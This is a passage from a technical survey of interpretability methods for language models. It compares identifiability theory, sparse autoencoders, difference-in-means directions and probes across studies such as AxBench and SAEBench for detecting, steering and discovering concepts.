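where p(z) is the density for the whole archive. Now take two collections, with redness b₁ and b₂. Dividing one density by the other cancels both p(z) and the term with (a·z)², which leaves

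log(p_b₁(z) / p_b₂(z)) = ((b₁ − b₂)/σ²) · (a·z) + constant

The function f stretches both densities by the same factor at every point, so this ratio is the same for the photographs as for the hidden variables. A perfect classifier of the two collections therefore has to compute redness, up to scale and a constant. Zhou and Klindt's proof for trained classifiers is similar but leaves an unknown mixing of the sources. That mixing does not arise here because the two collections differ in the filter for only one concept.

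For n one-dimensional concepts, Rajendran and colleagues assume the following:

- The function f is differentiable and never maps two values of z to the same input.
- The concepts are linearly independent, so none is a combination of the others.
- The noise in the filtering is Gaussian.
- The filtered collections vary enough in the concepts they filter for and in the values they select. This takes at least n + 1 collections.
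- For any two concepts, some collection filters for one of them and not for the other.

To state the fourth condition precisely, let M be a table with one row per collection and one column per concept, with 1/σ² where the collection filters for the concept and 0 elsewhere. Let B be the same table with each 1/σ² multiplied by the selected value. The condition is that M has rank n and that there is a list of weights v for which vᵀM = 0 and vᵀB has no zero entries. In the redness example, the weights 1 and −1 cancel the squared terms and leave (b₁ − b₂)/σ².

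Under these assumptions, every model that fits all the collections assigns the same values to each chosen concept, apart from order, scale and a constant offset. Including the unfiltered archive, n + 2 data sets are typically enough for n concepts. For five concepts in a space of 1,000 hidden dimensions, that means seven data sets, whereas methods that recover all the hidden variables would need about 1,000.

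The recovered concepts come with names because a person chose what to filter for, but a name is accurate only if the filtering matches it. If the people selecting "red" photographs mostly pick ripe fruit, the theorem guarantees recovery of whatever they responded to, which may be ripeness rather than redness.

In tests on artificial data with two to four concepts, the recovered values had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues then applied their ideas to LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to make its answers more truthful. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an earlier steering method. Their method also changed the model's other predictions more than the earlier one did. This experiment assumes that the model already represents truth along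 a line, so it shows a use of the theory but does not test the theorem.

#### Comparing classes instead of filtering

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) drops the assumption that concepts are linear. Its method needs only class labels, such as the species in a photograph, and assumes the concepts are independent of each other within a class. It also favors models with few links between classes and concepts.

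In the paper's example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the two classes separates the concepts only sharks have from those turtles have, but it doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body", because sharks have both and turtles have neither. Adding a sleek fish that eats only plankton would separate them, because "predator" would then be the only shark concept that both turtles and the new fish lack.

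Zheng and colleagues call the general requirement structural diversity. For every concept, there must be a group of classes in which only one class has that concept and the others together have all the remaining class-dependent concepts. Each concept is then identifiable up to an invertible function. This guarantee is weaker than Rajendran and colleagues', because the method could return the cube of redness instead of redness. If the classes are dog breeds that all bark and have fur, the condition fails for those traits, but the comparison theorem can still separate other concepts that are unique to a class.

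#### Preferring the simplest hierarchy

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data, to models that generate images from text. In its theory, a high-level concept such as "bicycle" depends on a coherent arrangement of parts such as wheels, a frame and handlebars. A part is identifiable if some group of higher-level concepts has only that part in common. For example, "wheel" is identifiable if bicycles and carts share wheels and nothing else. But if knights always appear with horses, the method learns a single concept that combines the two.

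If this condition holds and the data vary enough, any other model that generates the same images and uses no more parts per concept must contain the same concepts, up to reordering and invertible functions. In practice, Kong and colleagues train TopK SAEs at three stages of image generation and then search for causal links between the features. Strengthening one high-level feature changed a cat's whole face, while strengthening a lower-level one changed only its eyes.

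They also used the features to suppress nudity. On one set of prompts, a nudity detector's score fell from 17.8 for the original model to 0.25. The paper claims the best results on all its benchmarks, but in its table a rival method did slightly better on another set, where it scored 0.70 against 1.05.

These results are better evidence that the method is useful than that its decomposition is unique. The theorem limits how many parts each concept has, whereas TopK limits how many features are active on each image. An SAE can satisfy the TopK limit and still violate the theorem's, and nobody knows how many parts the true concepts have.

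### SAEs compared with labelled examples

With enough labelled examples, a researcher can find a direction for a known concept without a theory of its sources. The simplest method, the difference in means, subtracts the average activation vector of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Rajendran and colleagues explain that this should work because, if the texts vary in many other ways, those differences cancel in the averages and only the concept's direction remains. They don't cancel if something else always changes with the concept, for example if all the positive reviews are about restaurants and none of the negative ones are.

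In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such methods with SAEs on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts for each layer from the published labels of SAE features. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The detection test included difficult texts that used a related word in a different sense.

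The detection score is the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher value than a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The steering score is their harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. The table shows averages over two layers in each model.

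| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component of the texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
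| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, without the network | 0.914 | not tested |

SAE features chosen by their labels detected concepts poorly, even though the concepts came from those labels. Using labelled examples to choose the feature instead closed about 90% of the gap to the difference in means (0.222 of 0.247). Most of the problem was therefore in the labels or the choice of feature, and the SAE usually had a suitable direction. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the problem to the labels, because automatic labelling favours single words over more abstract themes.

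A classifier that used only word counts, and no information from inside the network, scored 0.914, so a high detection score is little evidence about how the network represents a concept.

In steering, the difference in means beat the labelled SAE feature in roughly 60% of comparisons, counting ties as half, so the SAE feature was often just as good. Both did far worse than prompting, which is probably the better choice when the only goal is to get a chatbot to mention a topic such as baseball.

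#### Reading a concept and writing it

The linear probe was almost the best detector and one of the worst at steering. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a concept moves a layer's activation vector along (1, 0), and some unrelated variation moves it along (1, 1). A concept of strength s with unrelated variation of strength n gives the vector (s + n, n). To measure s without interference from n, a probe has to use the direction (1, −1), since (s + n) − n = s.

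However, adding (1, −1) to the activations is a poor way to add the concept. This vector equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of the unrelated variation. The difference in means gives (1, 0) if the unrelated variation averages out. A known concept can therefore need one direction for reading and another for writing. SAEs also have separate encoder and decoder weights for reading and writing.

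#### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) show in *Steering LLMs?* that steering with SAEs works better when people's own labels guide the choice of features. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their questions. For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it fired, then matched the feature to the tag it predicted best. After removing rare tags, as well as features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, they kept only the 50 best matches.

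On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, features from several sites steered about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but less well than prompting. Removing the check on a feature's likely effect made little difference. Features that fired on the right posts therefore also tended to make the model write about the right topic, which was not guaranteed.

The comparison with LoRA is loose because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier study, which used other concepts. Prompting improved when they switched to simpler labels such as "baseball", so LoRA might have improved too. They also chose concepts for which the SAE had a good feature, while *AxBench* fixed the list of concepts before using labelled examples to choose among features. The experiment shows that some SAE features are good for steering, but the SAE may have no good feature for the particular concept a user has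 in mind.

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. They describe the earlier study by Wu and colleagues as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept.

### What *SAEBench* can and can't decide

A benchmark with several tasks should help a user choose between SAEs. *SAEBench* has eight tasks, most of which start with a concept the researcher already has.

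| Task | What it measures | Does it need known concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstructions | No |
| Automated interpretability | How well descriptions predict when features fire | No |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can detect a concept | Yes |
| Feature absorption | Whether first-letter features miss words they should fire on | Yes |
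| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier from using a misleading cue | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing a concept's features leaves other concepts intact | Yes |
| RAVEL | Whether a change to one fact leaves related facts alone, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether the model loses dangerous biology knowledge and keeps the rest | Yes |

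The benchmark covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved results on the two tasks that don't need known concepts. For most designs, it also worsened absorption and made misleading cues harder to remove. Someone who wants readable features and good reconstruction might therefore choose a wide SAE, while someone who wants to remove one concept cleanly might choose a narrow one or a Matryoshka SAE.

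The best number of active features also varies. Using fewer often makes them easier to interpret, while using more improves reconstruction and RAVEL scores. The paper suggests 50 to 150 as a compromise. It also advises against combining the eight scores into one, because any set of weights would be arbitrary.

Simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks. But on sparse probing, every SAE clearly outperformed a classifier using the same number of entries from the raw activation vector, which scored 0.65 at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. So SAEs are better than neurons for finding a known concept, even if labelled examples give a better direction.

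### Searching for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks that act on known concepts, such as detection and steering, where the user supplies the concept. A difference in means doesn't work for discovering unknown concepts, because nobody knows which texts to average. They suggest using SAEs to look for unknown concepts that bias a model's outputs, predict people's health or reveal that a medical model relies on a misleading cue.

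Another use is hypothesis generation, the subject of a 2025 paper by Movva and colleagues that Peng and colleagues cite. Suppose an editor wants to know why some headlines get more clicks. An SAE encodes each of 20,000 headlines as 1,000 features, and the editor uses half the headlines to test whether each feature is related to clicks. If 30 features are related to clicks and the test finds them all, a 5% false-positive rate means that about 49 of the other 970 will also pass by chance, for a total of about 79 candidates.

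The editor then writes a label for each candidate, such as "expresses surprise", and asks people to mark which of the remaining 10,000 headlines fit it. A second 5% test on these headlines should reduce the 49 candidates that passed by chance to two or three. The real ones should pass again if their labels are good and their effects are strong enough to detect.

The second half of the procedure does not depend on the SAE. The editor tests "expresses surprise" as people understand it, so the result holds even if another training run would not have found the feature. An absorbed feature that misses some headlines that express surprise can still suggest the right idea. An unstable or partly misleading dictionary is therefore less of a problem for discovery than for most other uses.

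A poor score on *AxBench* need not discourage researchers from using SAEs to search for unknown concepts, because the benchmark tests known ones. But to find out whether SAEs are the best way to search, researchers have to compare them with other sources of ideas, such as a language model that reads the headlines and proposes reasons for the clicks.

### Directions a model can put into words

Researchers could shorten the list of candidates by keeping only directions that the model can verbalize. They could strengthen a direction and see what the model writes about, much as Jørgensen and Hansen do to test their labels. Language models learn their words from people, so a direction that makes a model write about the sea has a name that people understand.

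However, people may not be able to tell from the name when the direction is active, since results for linear probes show that a direction good for reading a concept isn't always good for writing it. The sea direction might also respond to salt, blue paint and the word "see", none of which would be obvious from the model's stories about ships.

Keeping only verbalizable directions should make the remaining candidates easier to name. However, this filter could discard important parts of the computation, because a language model may compute with quantities that never appear in its output.

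### Three candidates for one layer

The developers of a language model that answers customers' e-mails might have three decompositions of the same layer: all its principal components, a standard SAE, and a difference in means for "the customer is angry". The following scores, from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), are illustrative. They are loosely based on the evidence, but no study has measured all five properties on one scale.

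| | PCA | SAE | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Legibility | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Faithfulness | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Coverage | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Task performance | 1 | 2 | 4 |

PCA always gives the same answer on the same data and can rebuild every activation vector exactly, but its components are usually mixtures that nobody can name. In *SAEBench*, the PCA baseline also used about as many components per input as the layer has dimensions, so a reader would have to consider all of them at once. The SAE covers most of the layer with features that are often readable, though many change from run to run.

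The difference in means is a simple formula, so its result depends only on the examples. It covers a single concept, so the developers can test its one direction thoroughly with interventions. Its faithfulness score is higher for that reason, but the score holds only if the tests go reasonably well.

Each purpose depends mainly on two of the five properties. In the next table, the more important property counts three times and the other twice, for a maximum total score of 25.

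| Purpose | Properties that count | PCA | SAE | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling a known behaviour | Task performance (× 3), legibility (× 2) | 5 | 14 | **20** |
| Searching for unknown behaviours | Coverage (× 3), legibility (× 2) | 17 | **20** | 11 |
| Making a scientific claim | Faithfulness (× 3), reproducibility (× 2) | 13 | 10 | **17** |

If the developers want to flag e-mails that the model treats as angry, the difference in means is the obvious choice. If they want to know what else affects the model's replies, the SAE is best and the difference in means, which can only find anger, is worst. If they want to claim that the model represents anger separately from other things, the difference in means is again best, followed by PCA and then the SAE.

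The last result shows the problem with adding scores. PCA's perfect reproducibility offsets its poor faithfulness in the total, but an unfaithful component doesn't support a claim about the network, however often it recurs. For a scientific claim, it makes more sense to judge each method by its lower score, which is 3 for the difference in means, 2 for the SAE and 1 for PCA.

The ranking also depends on the scope of the claim. If the developers want to list everything the layer represents, they need coverage too, and the lowest scores become 2 for the SAE and 1 for both the difference in means and PCA. The SAE now ranks first, but its score is too low to justify publishing the list as complete.

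The developers can use more than one method. Wu and colleagues point out that SAEs and supervised directions can complement each other. For example, the developers might use an SAE to discover that replies change when a customer mentions a lawyer. They could then switch to the better tools for known concepts by collecting e-mails that do and don't mention a lawyer, computing a difference in means, and testing it with interventions.

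### Whether usefulness can replace uniqueness

Some researchers accept a decomposition if it is useful for their purpose. Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and the case for using dictionaries for discovery doesn't require a unique dictionary either. Jørgensen and Hansen go further and suggest that successful steering can confirm that a feature's label is the "ground truth".

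Other researchers want a decomposition that comes with a guarantee. Kong and colleagues warn that interpretations without theoretical support may be subjective and therefore untrustworthy where the risks are high. Song and colleagues want features to be consistent so that research groups can build on one another's findings.

A useful decomposition is enough if the user can check the result without relying on the decomposition. The editor can test "expresses surprise" on new headlines, and the developers can compare the anger detector with human judgements. Neither result depends on the dictionary being unique.

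Steering is weaker evidence for a claim about the network. If strengthening a feature makes the model write about baseball, the feature is sufficient to cause this. But a difference in means, a fine-tuned direction and another SAE's feature might all have the same effect, so successful steering doesn't show which of them, if any, the model normally uses.

A decomposition's usefulness is least reassuring when an audit finds nothing, because a useful decomposition can still miss a dangerous concept. Suppose the concept has a 40% chance of getting its own feature in any one training run. A single SAE would miss it 60% of the time, no matter how many other useful features it contained. Five independent runs would all miss it about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so auditors can reduce this risk by training several SAEs and reading the features that differ between them. More runs won't help if the training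 objective leads every SAE to absorb the concept into other features.
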